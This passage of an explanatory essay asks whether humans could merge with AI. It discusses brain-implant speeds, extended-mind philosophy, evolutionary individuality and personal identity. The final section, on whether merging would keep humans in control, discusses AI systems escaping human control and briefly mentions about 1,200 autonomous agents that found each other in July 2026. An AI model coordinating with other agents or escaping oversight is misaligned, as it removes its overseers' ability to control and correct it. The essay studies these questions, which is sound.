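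A merger would prevent conflict only if it gave humans and AI compatible goals, and connecting them doesn't do that by itself. Humans belong to one species and still fight wars. Hudson (2017) points out in *We're not in the merge* that the idea of merging also assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

Elon Musk, who founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016, is more concerned with speed. He has argued that people take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out very slowly, with their voices or thumbs, so they couldn't keep up with even a friendly superintelligence. At Neuralink's 2019 technology presentation, he said that a fast enough brain link would give people the option of merging with AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise suggests that people may have to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world.

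Musk's plan can work only if engineers make the link much faster and the faster link helps people keep up with AI.

### What brain implants can do in late 2026

A brain-computer interface links the nervous system to a computer by reading or writing neural signals. To fit Neuralink's implant, a surgeon removes a small disc of skull and a robot sews threads carrying about 1,000 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. When the person then tries to move a hand, software translates the activity of neurons near the electrodes into cursor movements.

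Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. By late November it had more than 30, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). US regulators had just allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a large study that companies use to seek approval for a device, in people with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Probably no more than a few hundred people have had this type of implant, including the participants of other companies and universities.

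The most impressive speech results come from an academic trial called BrainGate2. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) describes how Casey Harrell, whose speech is very hard to understand, used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. When he tries to speak, 256 electrodes record activity in a brain region that coordinates speech. Software turns the signals into text, and a synthetic version of his old voice reads it aloud. He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute.

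In controlled tests the system got over 99% of words right. It did less well in daily life, where UC Davis Health says Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health, gives 79% and adds that he was able to correct another 13%. Together these make 92%, so the UC Davis Health figure probably includes sentences he had to fix.

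Researchers report some of these speeds in words and others in bits, so the table converts them. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. English text carries about one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter. At five characters a word, 12 words a minute is about one bit a second.

| Method | What it reads | Words a minute | Bits a second |
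|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis implant | Attempted speech | 56 | about 4.7 |
| Neuralink, typing | Imagined finger movements | up to 40 | about 3.3 |
| BrainGate, typing | Attempted finger movements | up to 22 | about 1.8 |
| Neuralink, cursor | Attempted hand movements | | up to 11.32 |
| Ordinary conversation | | 140 | about 11.7 |
| Ordinary computer mouse | | | 8 to 10 |

The BrainGate typing figure comes from Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), and the cursor record from Neuralink. The other Neuralink figure and both figures for ordinary communication are from Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a fan site's summary of the company's announcements. The cursor rates come from a clicking game, while the other rates are for language, so the two kinds are only roughly comparable.

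These devices have transformed some people's lives. Harrell can work, send emails and talk to his daughter, who hardly remembers his natural voice. But a healthy person would gain nothing from them yet. Harrell's implant lets him communicate at 40% of the speed of conversation, and many people can type 40 words a minute without an implant.

The hardware can also fail. Some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, came loose. Musk said only 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes still worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla Mag reports that after changes to the implant, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that its software could run for weeks without recalibration.

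Surgery might not be necessary. Meta trained an AI model to work out what nine volunteers were typing from the magnetic fields around their heads. Each volunteer spent ten hours in a scanner. The system read typing movements they could already make, so it doesn't offer healthy people a faster way to communicate.

### Reading is further along than writing

Kurzweil's merger needs a link in both directions, because the cloud would have to send ideas back to the brain. Neuralink's present implant is for reading neural activity, which it records and translates into computer commands, according to Tesla Mag. The company is also developing Blindsight, which is meant to give blind people some vision by stimulating the brain. By the end of October 2026, it had not announced a date for testing Blindsight in people.

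Other devices have sent signals into the nervous system for decades. Cochlear implants convey sound by stimulating the auditory nerve, and about a million people have had one. Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating areas deep in the brain, and researchers have produced artificial sensations of touch. These devices produce sensations or change how a brain region behaves. No device can insert a thought, such as the proof of a theorem. Nobody knows which neurons it would have to stimulate, and they would differ from person to person.

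Reading from the brain has a similar limit. Harrell's implant picks up his attempts to say words, not the ideas behind them. In a magazine article also called *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance exaggerates by writing that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". Software trained on brain signals interprets Arbaugh's attempts to move the cursor, but any chatbot he uses runs on a distant server, as it does for everyone else.

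A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so an implant with 1,000 electrodes has one for every 86 million neurons. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink plans to increase the number of electrodes to 3,000, or one for every 29 million.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, hopes to reach far more neurons without electrodes. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that the company raised $252 million from OpenAI and others to develop ultrasound-based interfaces. According to Inc. Russia, its long-term aim is to use molecules to connect with billions of neurons. A Kurzweil-style merger would probably need a connection on that scale. When Merge Labs announced the funding in January 2026, it described plans rather than results in people.

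### Ten bits a second

Even a perfect link might not make people communicate much faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neurobiologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that human behaviour carries around 10 bits of information a second across very different tasks.

A very fast typist, for example, manages 120 words a minute. That is 10 characters a second, or about 10 bits. Zheng and Meister also used a competition in which people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so somebody who memorises one takes in about 65 bits. A champion who studied the cube for 5.5 seconds therefore managed

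65 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second

The senses collect roughly a billion bits a second, about 100 million times as much as people act on, and the brain discards the rest.

Musk agrees with Zheng and Meister that people express themselves slowly, but disagrees with them about the cause. Musk has said that the brain holds rich concepts and has to compress them into speech or typing. If he is right, an implant could transmit the concepts directly. Zheng and Meister think that conscious thought is itself slow. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead. Social Capital, an investment firm, cites the same rate to argue for brain implants, concluding that "an upgrade is needed", but that follows only if the fingers and mouth are what slow people down.

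To test this, Zheng and Meister looked at a task that needs no fingers or speech. In the game Twenty Questions, one player silently thinks of something and another tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million, so the first player's choice contains about 20 bits. People take a few seconds to think of something, so the rate is again about 10 bits a second or less.

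This is good evidence that people *choose* slowly, but a thought may contain more than the choice. Someone who thinks of the Eiffel Tower may also picture its arches and the colour of the sky, which the game doesn't count. Zheng and Meister reply that mental images feel more detailed than they are, and that people can report very little of what they seem to see. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because people can report an image only through speech or some other slow channel.

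Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, objected in 2025 that the brain as a whole works much faster than 10 bits a second. Somebody walking over rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking about it, and Zheng and Meister's tasks leave this out. The objection is correct about the brain, but it gives little support to Musk's plan. An implant that read those signals might control a robotic leg very well, but it wouldn't help anybody explain an idea more quickly.

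Implants have so far caught up with the mouse but not gone far beyond it, which fits Zheng and Meister's prediction better than Musk's. Popular Science reports that in 2024 Musk expected to beat the record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come" and mentioned 100 bits a second. Arbaugh's best score that summer was 9.51 bits a second, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. The record in October 2026 was 11.32, only 19% higher.

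Still, the clicking game itself may limit how fast players can go. They have to find a highlighted square in a grid, move the cursor there and click. Choosing one of 900 squares conveys about 9.8 bits, so 11.32 bits a second is slightly more than one correct click a second. Going much faster would be hard because players have to see each new square before reacting to it. A better test would be whether people with implants can express new ideas much faster than anyone can talk. Tesla Mag reports that Musk predicted at the end of October 2026 that Neuralink's users would pass the fastest human speech and typing within a few years.

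Some companies already advertise much higher rates. Paradromics claims more than 200 bits a second on a benchmark it devised for its own implant. But the benchmark measures how much information the device can collect, not how fast somebody can communicate with it. If a person can produce only 10 bits a second, a device with a higher capacity won't help them communicate faster.

Ten bits a second is enough to give instructions. "Build me a website for my bakery" contains about 33 bits and could keep an AI agent busy for an hour. Checking the results at that speed is much harder. If the agent writes 6,000 words a minute and its user reads 240, the user needs 100 minutes to read what the agent writes in four. Sending the text straight to the brain would help only if the user could also understand it faster.

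### Merging without an implant

Altman's version of merger may not need a faster link. In his 2017 essay, he wrote that people could put electrodes in their brains or "just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had started a few years earlier, as people and algorithms began to change each other, and he expected it to be gradual and therefore hard to notice. He still held this view in 2025, writing that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

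This view has some merit. A phone already gives its owner access to AI at about the speed of the best brain implants, without the risks of surgery. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some Claude users in a study by Sharma and colleagues seemed unable to make everyday decisions without a chatbot. Someone who consults AI about every decision may depend on it more than Harrell depends on his implant, which only carries his own words.

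But people can depend on something without becoming one entity with it, as they do with electricity and their doctors. When a phone's battery dies, its user is still a complete person, and the chatbot keeps working for everyone else. Hudson agreed in 2017 that it was worth looking for signs of a merge, but was fairly sure that it had not started.

Altman's own examples, however, describe people losing influence over their choices. He wrote that phones "control us and tell us what to do when", that social media determine how people feel, and that he had found it very hard to resist what algorithms pushed him to do. These examples fit passive loss of control much better than a partnership in which people and AI become one. If Altman is right that a merge begins this way, its early stages may look the same as the loss of control it is supposed to prevent.

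### Torres's criticism

Émile Torres, a philosopher and frequent critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, thinks talk of merging conceals the end of humanity. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them". Torres responds in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) by quoting Altman's older statements. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that "the full-on-crazy version" of merging was to upload human brains to the cloud, and that he would love that. Torres adds that Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for this purpose.

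Torres argues that Altman effectively offers two outcomes. Superintelligent AI might get rid of humanity, or people might survive by becoming digital themselves. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories so easily that the boundaries between individuals would break down. Torres calls them "digital posthumans" and considers them a new species, so on this view even the good outcome leaves no humans in the ordinary sense.

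This objection works well against uploading and Moravec's surgery, which destroys the brain, but less well against the other things people call merging. Harrell is no less human for speaking through a computer, and befriending a chatbot doesn't require giving up one's body. Kurzweil would also reject the premise, since he thinks a mind can remain human without biology. He expects some of the same changes that Torres calls replacement, but considers them growth.

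Torres also asks who would own the computers that run uploaded minds, and who could afford to merge. These are fair questions even about a modest implant, because the company that makes it could change its software or stop supporting it. Torres's claim that technology billionaires will never let ordinary people join them is less convincing, because companies usually want as many customers as possible, and Subsense hopes to sell its interface as a consumer product. A more likely problem is that ordinary people will be able to merge, but only under a contract they haven't read.

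The article's subheading also claims that, as AI spreads into every part of life, many people are "growing inured" to a push to digitise the world, including humanity itself. If so, people might accept being replaced without ever deciding to. But a Pew Research Center survey of American adults, published in 2022, found little enthusiasm for even a mild version of merging. 56% said the widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be a bad idea for society, and 13% said it would be a good one. The survey predates ChatGPT, so attitudes may have softened since.

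## When would a human and an AI count as one entity?

Kurzweil describes merging with AI as growth, while Torres describes uploading as the end of humanity. They could agree on every technical detail of a merger and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what makes somebody one continuing person. Philosophers and biologists have worked out three tests that bear on the dispute, and the same person can pass one and fail another. The cognitive test is whether an AI system does part of a person's thinking. The evolutionary test is whether humans and AI reproduce as a unit, so that natural selection acts on the pair. The identity test is whether the person who enters a merger still exists afterwards.

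### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The extended mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the skull. Their first example was Tetris, a computer game of falling shapes. To see whether a shape will fit, a player can rotate it in imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. If a brain implant rotated shapes as fast as the button does, most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

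Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook plays the role of her memory. If Otto had a twin with an identical brain who had written down 51st Street by mistake, the twin would believe the museum was on 51st Street.

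Otto's notebook has four features that make it such a clear case:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He trusts what he finds automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. They did not require a fast connection, because someone whose memory had only a slow link to the rest of her brain would still believe what she remembered. They also did not require a constant one, since Otto can't read in the dark and Inga can't recall much while asleep. By this test, people could merge with AI through a phone, without the high-speed implant that Musk wants.

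In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably not count as part of a person's mind, except perhaps for somebody unusually reliant on it, skilled with it and trusting of it. A chatbot comes closer, but Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, whereas a chatbot composes answers its user has never seen, much as a friend would. Somebody who checks a chatbot's answers also does not trust them automatically, as Otto trusted his notebook, so AI is most clearly part of the minds of people who have stopped checking it.

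Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that readily take in non-biological resources. If he is right, people who think with AI are continuing what they already did with pen and paper. Merging with AI would then be less alarming, but becoming a hybrid couldn't be the threshold that futurists are waiting for, because people would have been hybrids since they learned to write.

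In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) think generative AI needs its own category. They use "midtended" to describe thinking that falls between creation a person directs from within and a process extended by outside resources. For example, a writer who types half a sentence and accepts the ending an AI system suggests has neither planned those words nor looked them up.

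### Is a connection enough?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of assuming that anything closely connected to a thinker must be part of the thinker. They ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" and attribute to Clark the answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. A nerve that makes a muscle contract is closely connected to the muscle but isn't part of it.

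The joke is slightly unfair, because Clark and Chalmers relied on more than the connection. They argued that Otto's notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory. Adams and Aizawa think playing the same role is not enough, because the kind of process also matters. They propose that thinking has to involve representations whose meaning does not come from social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because English speakers use those marks that way, but nobody had to agree on what the activity of Inga's neurons means. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

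According to Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the brain and deny only that any does. Their case therefore depends on evidence, some of which is now out of date. They argued that consumer electronics process information differently from brains, which is why brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while the devices could not. AI systems now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could still be right, because these systems may work very differently from brains, but they can no longer infer that difference from machines' inability to do these tasks.

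If an AI system did have representations with their own meaning, it might be a second mind rather than part of its user's. But Clark and Chalmers say that in an unusually close couple, one partner might store some of the other's beliefs, as Otto's notebook does for him. The couple would still be two people, so an AI system can likewise be part of somebody's mind without the two becoming a single entity.

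Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, sets a stricter standard, with five levels of integration.

| Level | What it involves | Shi's view of where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | Taking the AI away would not change the person's habits of thought | Current tools |
| Scaffolding | The AI organises information, but the person supplies the goals and the judgement | Common |
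| Recurrent coupling | Over many sessions, each regularly affects what the other does next | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | Shared records make their future behaviour depend on their joint history | Possible with AI agents |
| Constitutive integration | They jointly keep and revise memories of events and use them in many kinds of thinking | Not established |

Frequent use is not enough for the highest level. A navigation app is still scaffolding, even for someone who can't find their way without it. Better evidence would be that a person's recollections changed the AI's records and the AI's retrieval changed what the person later remembered. Shi also wants errors to be correctable and the person to keep authority over the result. A user who questions everything could therefore do well on Shi's criteria but badly on those of Clark and Chalmers, who look for automatic trust.

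### Reproducing as a pair

Shi points out that biological collectives can be evolutionary individuals without having a mind. An evolutionary individual varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a unit, so selection acts on the whole unit. A honeybee colony is an example, because colonies differ from one another, they produce daughter colonies that resemble them, and some produce more than others.

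The complex cell, which makes up all animals, plants and fungi, is biologists' model for a merger between unlike partners. It began as a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that had each reproduced independently. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. They have lost most of their genes, can't live alone and pass to the next generation inside the cell. In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) traced most of the cell's conserved systems to the archaeon and found that the bacterium contributed less, mainly to systems involved in energy.

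The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks a simple rule could start humans and AI on a similar path. Everybody would have to carry an AI device, and parents would have to copy the contents of theirs onto a new device for each child. Nobody would need to alter human DNA. Pairs of humans and devices would differ from one another and have offspring that resembled them. If some devices helped their owners raise more children, natural selection would act on the pairs. Parents already do this to a small extent when they hand down a phone with their apps still on it.

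Rainey uses an experiment to illustrate how an outside rule can make selection act on pairs. Researchers mixed two strains of a bacterium, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, and put some of the mixture into each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 wells and used two small samples from each to start 60 new ones. When they chose wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells with the most even mixture, both strains survived. Neither strain had evolved to help the other, so it was the researchers' rule that kept both alive.

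Rainey expects that partners selected together for long enough would come to depend on each other. Repealing the rule would separate humans from their devices before this tipping point, but not after it, because their dependence would keep them together. A mathematical model supports this prediction for microbes, but the experiment with red and green bacteria did not test it.

Rainey calls such a transition "imminently realizable". The rule may be possible soon, but selection would be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations, at 25 years each, would take 875 years. Engineers would redesign the AI many times in that period.

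Redesign also weakens inheritance, which selection needs. In the standard equation that animal breeders use,

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between the parents' average and the population's average, and heritability is the fraction of that difference that appears in their offspring. Suppose the pairs that reproduce average 10 points above the population on some trait. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation averages 5 points higher than the last. If companies update the devices so often that heritability falls to 0.02, the gain is 0.2 points. An update that made all the devices identical would leave no differences on the AI side for selection to act on.

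### Three routes to a new individual

Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, later considered a merger on a larger scale. Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reproduces the opening of their article, which imagines a non-replicating AI that is spread throughout the world's societies and works as a unit. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises a possible division of labour in which humans would provide reproduction and energy and AI would be the information hub, but calls the idea speculative.

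In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) sets a stricter standard for what would count as one entity. "Autogenic" means the new component comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from humans, instead of joining from outside. He distinguishes three routes.

On the *infrastructure* route, AI systems persist and improve but do not reproduce. Today's large language models broadly fit this description, since companies retrain them and keep the improvements. The models may influence whom people meet and how many children they have, but that is not enough to create a new individual, because the combination of human and AI has no offspring. Children in different families do not inherit different versions of ChatGPT from their parents. Likewise, dairy farming changed human evolution by favouring adults who could digest milk, but humans and cows remained separate organisms. Rainey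 mentions one borderline case, in which institutions would allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

On the *replicating AI* route, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages, then form lasting partnerships with humans. This is the closest parallel to the complex cell. The partners' interests could diverge, so a stable partnership would need some way of dealing with cheats.

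In the *inheritance* route, which Rainey proposed earlier, children receive AI shaped by their parents. He considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The human and the AI would then share a line of descent, as a cell and its mitochondria do.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* also suggests that businesses could become evolutionary individuals. They compete, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit staff and build a similar company. This seems more plausible than the family version, because companies could have a commercial reason to make copies and could do so in months instead of decades. But the new individual would be the company, and its employees would be replaceable parts who could still resign.

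The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey wants to establish how biologists could recognise such a transition, but he does not predict that any of this will happen.

### Would the person still be there?

Even if a human and an AI can think together or reproduce together, that doesn't settle whether the person would survive a merger. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), Chalmers imagined a man called Dave whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. Moravec's robot surgeon does something similar in a single operation.

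Chalmers argues that Dave survives because replacing 1% of a brain with a perfect substitute does not turn its owner into somebody else. Dave after each month is therefore the same person as Dave the month before. If *a* is the same person as *b*, and *b* is the same person as *c*, then *a* is the same person as *c*, so after 100 months the man with the artificial brain is still the original Dave.

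Chalmers used a similar argument about consciousness. If Dave lost his consciousness along the way, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, a single tiny replacement would have ended it. If it faded, Dave would keep insisting that his experiences were vivid when they had almost gone, because circuits that do the same job produce the same behaviour. Chalmers thought both were implausible and was reasonably confident that Dave would survive.

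But the argument from small steps can also lead to false conclusions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a surgeon replacing some of his cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo. Parfit would still be there if the surgeon replaced only a few, but replacing them all would produce a copy of Garbo, with her memories and character. No single step seems to turn Parfit into somebody else, so the argument implies that the person at the end is still Parfit, which is plainly false.

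The case for Dave's survival is stronger than the case for someone who merges with AI, because Dave's new parts work exactly like the old ones. The parts added in a merger would work differently, since the purpose is to change how the person thinks. A person whose intelligence had grown a millionfold, as Kurzweil predicts, would fall somewhere between Dave and the copy of Garbo, and Chalmers's argument would not show that they had survived.

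Parfit concluded that in the middle cases the question "Would it still be me?" has no further answer once we know all the physical and psychological facts. He thought survival matters because of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits. He called a person on one day and a person on the next *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many direct connections as hold over a day in the lives of nearly all actual people. A chain of these strong connections links a person's childhood to their old age.

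The speed of change therefore matters. An operation that cut 90% of someone's connections overnight would break the chain, while the same change spread over ten years would leave every link strong. Few direct connections would remain between the first year and the last, though, and Parfit thought that direct connections mattered too.

The American philosopher Susan Schneider gives identity more weight. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that people who choose to merge with AI expect to be there to enjoy the result, but that a radical enough enhancement could end their lives and create somebody else. She argues mainly against Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern. A computer could run the same pattern twice, and the two copies could lead separate lives. They would then be two people, and the original can't be identical to both, so identity must depend on something besides the pattern.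 If it depends on the continued existence of the same brain, uploading kills the person. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness, so replacing enough of the brain with them might leave no conscious person at all.

Parfit would reply to the problem of copies that having two successors with all of somebody's memories and plans is not as bad as having none. Most of what people want from survival would remain, even without strict identity. Another reply is that everybody already changes enormously. A woman of forty has almost none of the thoughts and habits she had at two, and nobody thinks the toddler died. But Schneider could answer that the toddler survived because she kept the same living brain.

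The best reply, which also works against Torres, is that a chatbot or an implant that leaves the brain intact does not replace anybody. If the owner dislikes the result, a surgeon may be able to remove the implant. Schneider's argument shows only that a merger might be fatal. That risk is a strong reason to avoid a procedure that irreversibly destroys the brain, but a weak reason to refuse a device that can be switched off.

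### Ten years with the same assistant

Suppose a woman called Ruth has used one AI assistant every day for ten years, which is longer than anyone has yet used a modern chatbot. It keeps her calendar and notes, reminds her who people are, drafts her letters and advises her at work. The company that runs it has replaced the underlying model many times but kept her records. The table compares her with somebody who has a speech implant like Casey Harrell's, and with Dave after 100 months.

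| Test | Ruth | Person with a speech implant | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the technology part of the person's mind, by Clark and Chalmers's conditions? | Her records are, its advice may not be | No, at least not as a store of beliefs | Yes |
| Do they reproduce as a unit? | No | No | No |
| Is this still the original person? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Ruth's records are much like Otto's notebook, because she put the information there and uses it without questioning it. The assistant's new advice is a more doubtful case, since she has never accepted it before and may want to check it. Adams and Aizawa would probably exclude the records as well. By Shi's standard, Ruth has reached recurrent coupling and perhaps partial informational integration. To go further, she and the assistant would have to keep shared memories. For example, the assistant might retrieve an account of an old quarrel with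 her sister that changes how Ruth remembers it. Ruth might then correct the record, and both of them would use the new version when she next writes to her sister.

None of this makes Ruth and her assistant an evolutionary individual. Her children started with empty accounts of their own. If she left her records to her daughter, that would be a small step along the inheritance route, but selection would require many families to do the same and their assistants to affect how many children each family raised.

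Ruth also remains the person she was ten years ago, since her brain has continued throughout. It is harder to say what would happen to her if the company deleted her account. Clark and Chalmers regard Otto himself as a combination of a man and a notebook, so on their view Ruth would lose part of herself. Suppose they are right, and 60% of her psychological connections run through the assistant, as memories and plans that she can reach only there. Deleting it overnight would leave 40%, which is less than half, so by Parfit's definition the woman who woke up the next morning would not be strongly connected to Ruth. It is hard to believe that deleting her account would kill Ruth. Either connections outside the brain should count for less, or Parfit's definition is too crude.

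The speech implant sits inside its owner's skull but does less of his thinking than Ruth's assistant does of hers, because it only passes on words he is trying to say. If an implant stored facts for him, Clark and Chalmers would presumably count it as part of his mind, like Otto's notebook. Adams and Aizawa could accept it too if it worked enough like biological memory, because they object to the kind of process, not its location. He would still fail the evolutionary test, since his children would be born without the implant. Doubts about whether he was the same person would become serious only if implants replaced much of his brain or greatly changed how he thought.

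### A boundary without a sharp edge

None of the tests has a precise point at which two entities become one. Clark and Chalmers say that the notion of belief applies less and less well as a case shares fewer features with Otto's, and that some intermediate cases may have no definite answer. Shi's levels are graded too. Heritability can take any value from 0 to 1, so a pair can be an evolutionary individual to a small degree. A government could introduce Rainey's inheritance rule on a particular day, but the dependence between the human and the AI in each pair would still take generations to evolve.

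Arguments about Dave and Parfit have the same form as an ancient Greek puzzle, the sorites. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap. Repeating this until one grain remains seems to prove that one grain is a heap. Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, reply that one particular grain makes the difference, but nobody can know which. On that view, Dave could cease to exist in a particular month, but nobody could know which month it was. Others think there is no correct answer in borderline cases.

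Such a series can be dangerous even if each step seems harmless. If every monthly replacement had a 1% chance of ending Dave's life, his chance of surviving all 100 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Someone who judged each replacement separately might accept them all, but would probably refuse a single operation with a 63% chance of death.

The difference between one entity and two can be real without a sharp boundary, just as a heap of sand differs from a single grain. Biologists agree, for example, that the complex cell came from a partnership between two microbes, but Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026) report in *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis* that the timing and the contributions of other possible partners are still contentious. There may never have been a first moment when the microbes were one organism, but the mitochondrion,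 which descends from one of them, can no longer live outside the cell.

People can draw a sharp line even where none exists in nature. Many countries let people vote from their eighteenth birthday, although nobody matures overnight. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with somebody's environment could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. A court might one day have to decide whether deleting Ruth's records damaged property or injured Ruth. It could reasonably draw the line in several places, but it would be unreasonable to count deleting a week-old account as an injury, or destroying half of Dave's artificial brain as only property damage.

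## Would merging with AI keep humans in control?

Some people want to merge with AI for protection. They argue that if AI became part of people, there would be no separate AI to take control from them. Altman and Musk have both made versions of this argument. In the slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the technologist Trent McConaghy proposes countering superintelligent AI with superintelligent humans whose brains connect to computers. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) also treats brain implants as a countermeasure to AI, along with organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

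The argument works only if four things are true:

- No powerful AI remains outside the merger, or merged people are strong enough to restrain it.
- A person combined with AI can keep up with AI working alone.
- The AI part serves the person's goals, and nobody else can change that.
- People can merge before AI systems escape their control.

Taken literally, the argument fails on the first point. The 1,200 or so OpenAI agents that found each other in July 2026 were not part of anybody's mind, and they would still have been separate if everyone at OpenAI and Hugging Face had had a perfect brain link that week. Getting rid of every separate party would require a ban on AI agents that run on their own, and a world that could enforce that ban could probably control AI without anybody merging. So the argument has to rely on merged people being able to match separate AI systems.

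### The slow part

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He discusses human-AI hybrids as one proposed form of control, but expects the human part to become a bottleneck as the AI part improves.

Amdahl's law shows how bad the bottleneck could be. The computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward the idea in 1967 to work out how much a computer gains from extra processors. If a person does a fraction *h* of a job at normal speed and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job runs

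1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

times as fast. Take a job that used to last ten hours, one of which still needs a person. If AI works 100 times faster, it finishes the other nine hours' work in 5.4 minutes. The job now lasts just over 65 minutes, so it runs about 9 times as fast. AI doing everything would finish in six minutes, 100 times as fast.

| Share of the work a person does | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster |
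|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 |
| None | 100 | 1,000 |

In the top row, making the AI ten times faster speeds up the whole job by only 8%. A brain link that made the person faster would help, but doubling the person's speed on their tenth of the job only raises the first figure from 9.2 to 17. Even that may be optimistic if Zheng and Meister are right that conscious thought is itself slow. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies* favours adding technology to the brain over replacing parts of it, because an add-on is less affected by the brain's limits. But any work that still has to pass through the original brain will be slow.

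Firms that remove the person then have a competitive advantage. A firm without people could finish about eleven of these jobs while a rival that kept them finished one. The rival couldn't catch up by running many jobs at once, because each would still need an hour of somebody's time.

However, this assumes that AI can do the person's tenth of the work as well as the person can. If it can't, the faster firm does worse work, and clients have a reason to pay for the slower one. Competition pushes people out only once they stop improving the result, which took a while in chess.

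### How long chess teams needed people

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could both consult chess programs. From 2005 to 2008, "freestyle" tournaments admitted any combination of people and programs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), the mixed teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best humans and the best machines, even though the programs were already superhuman.

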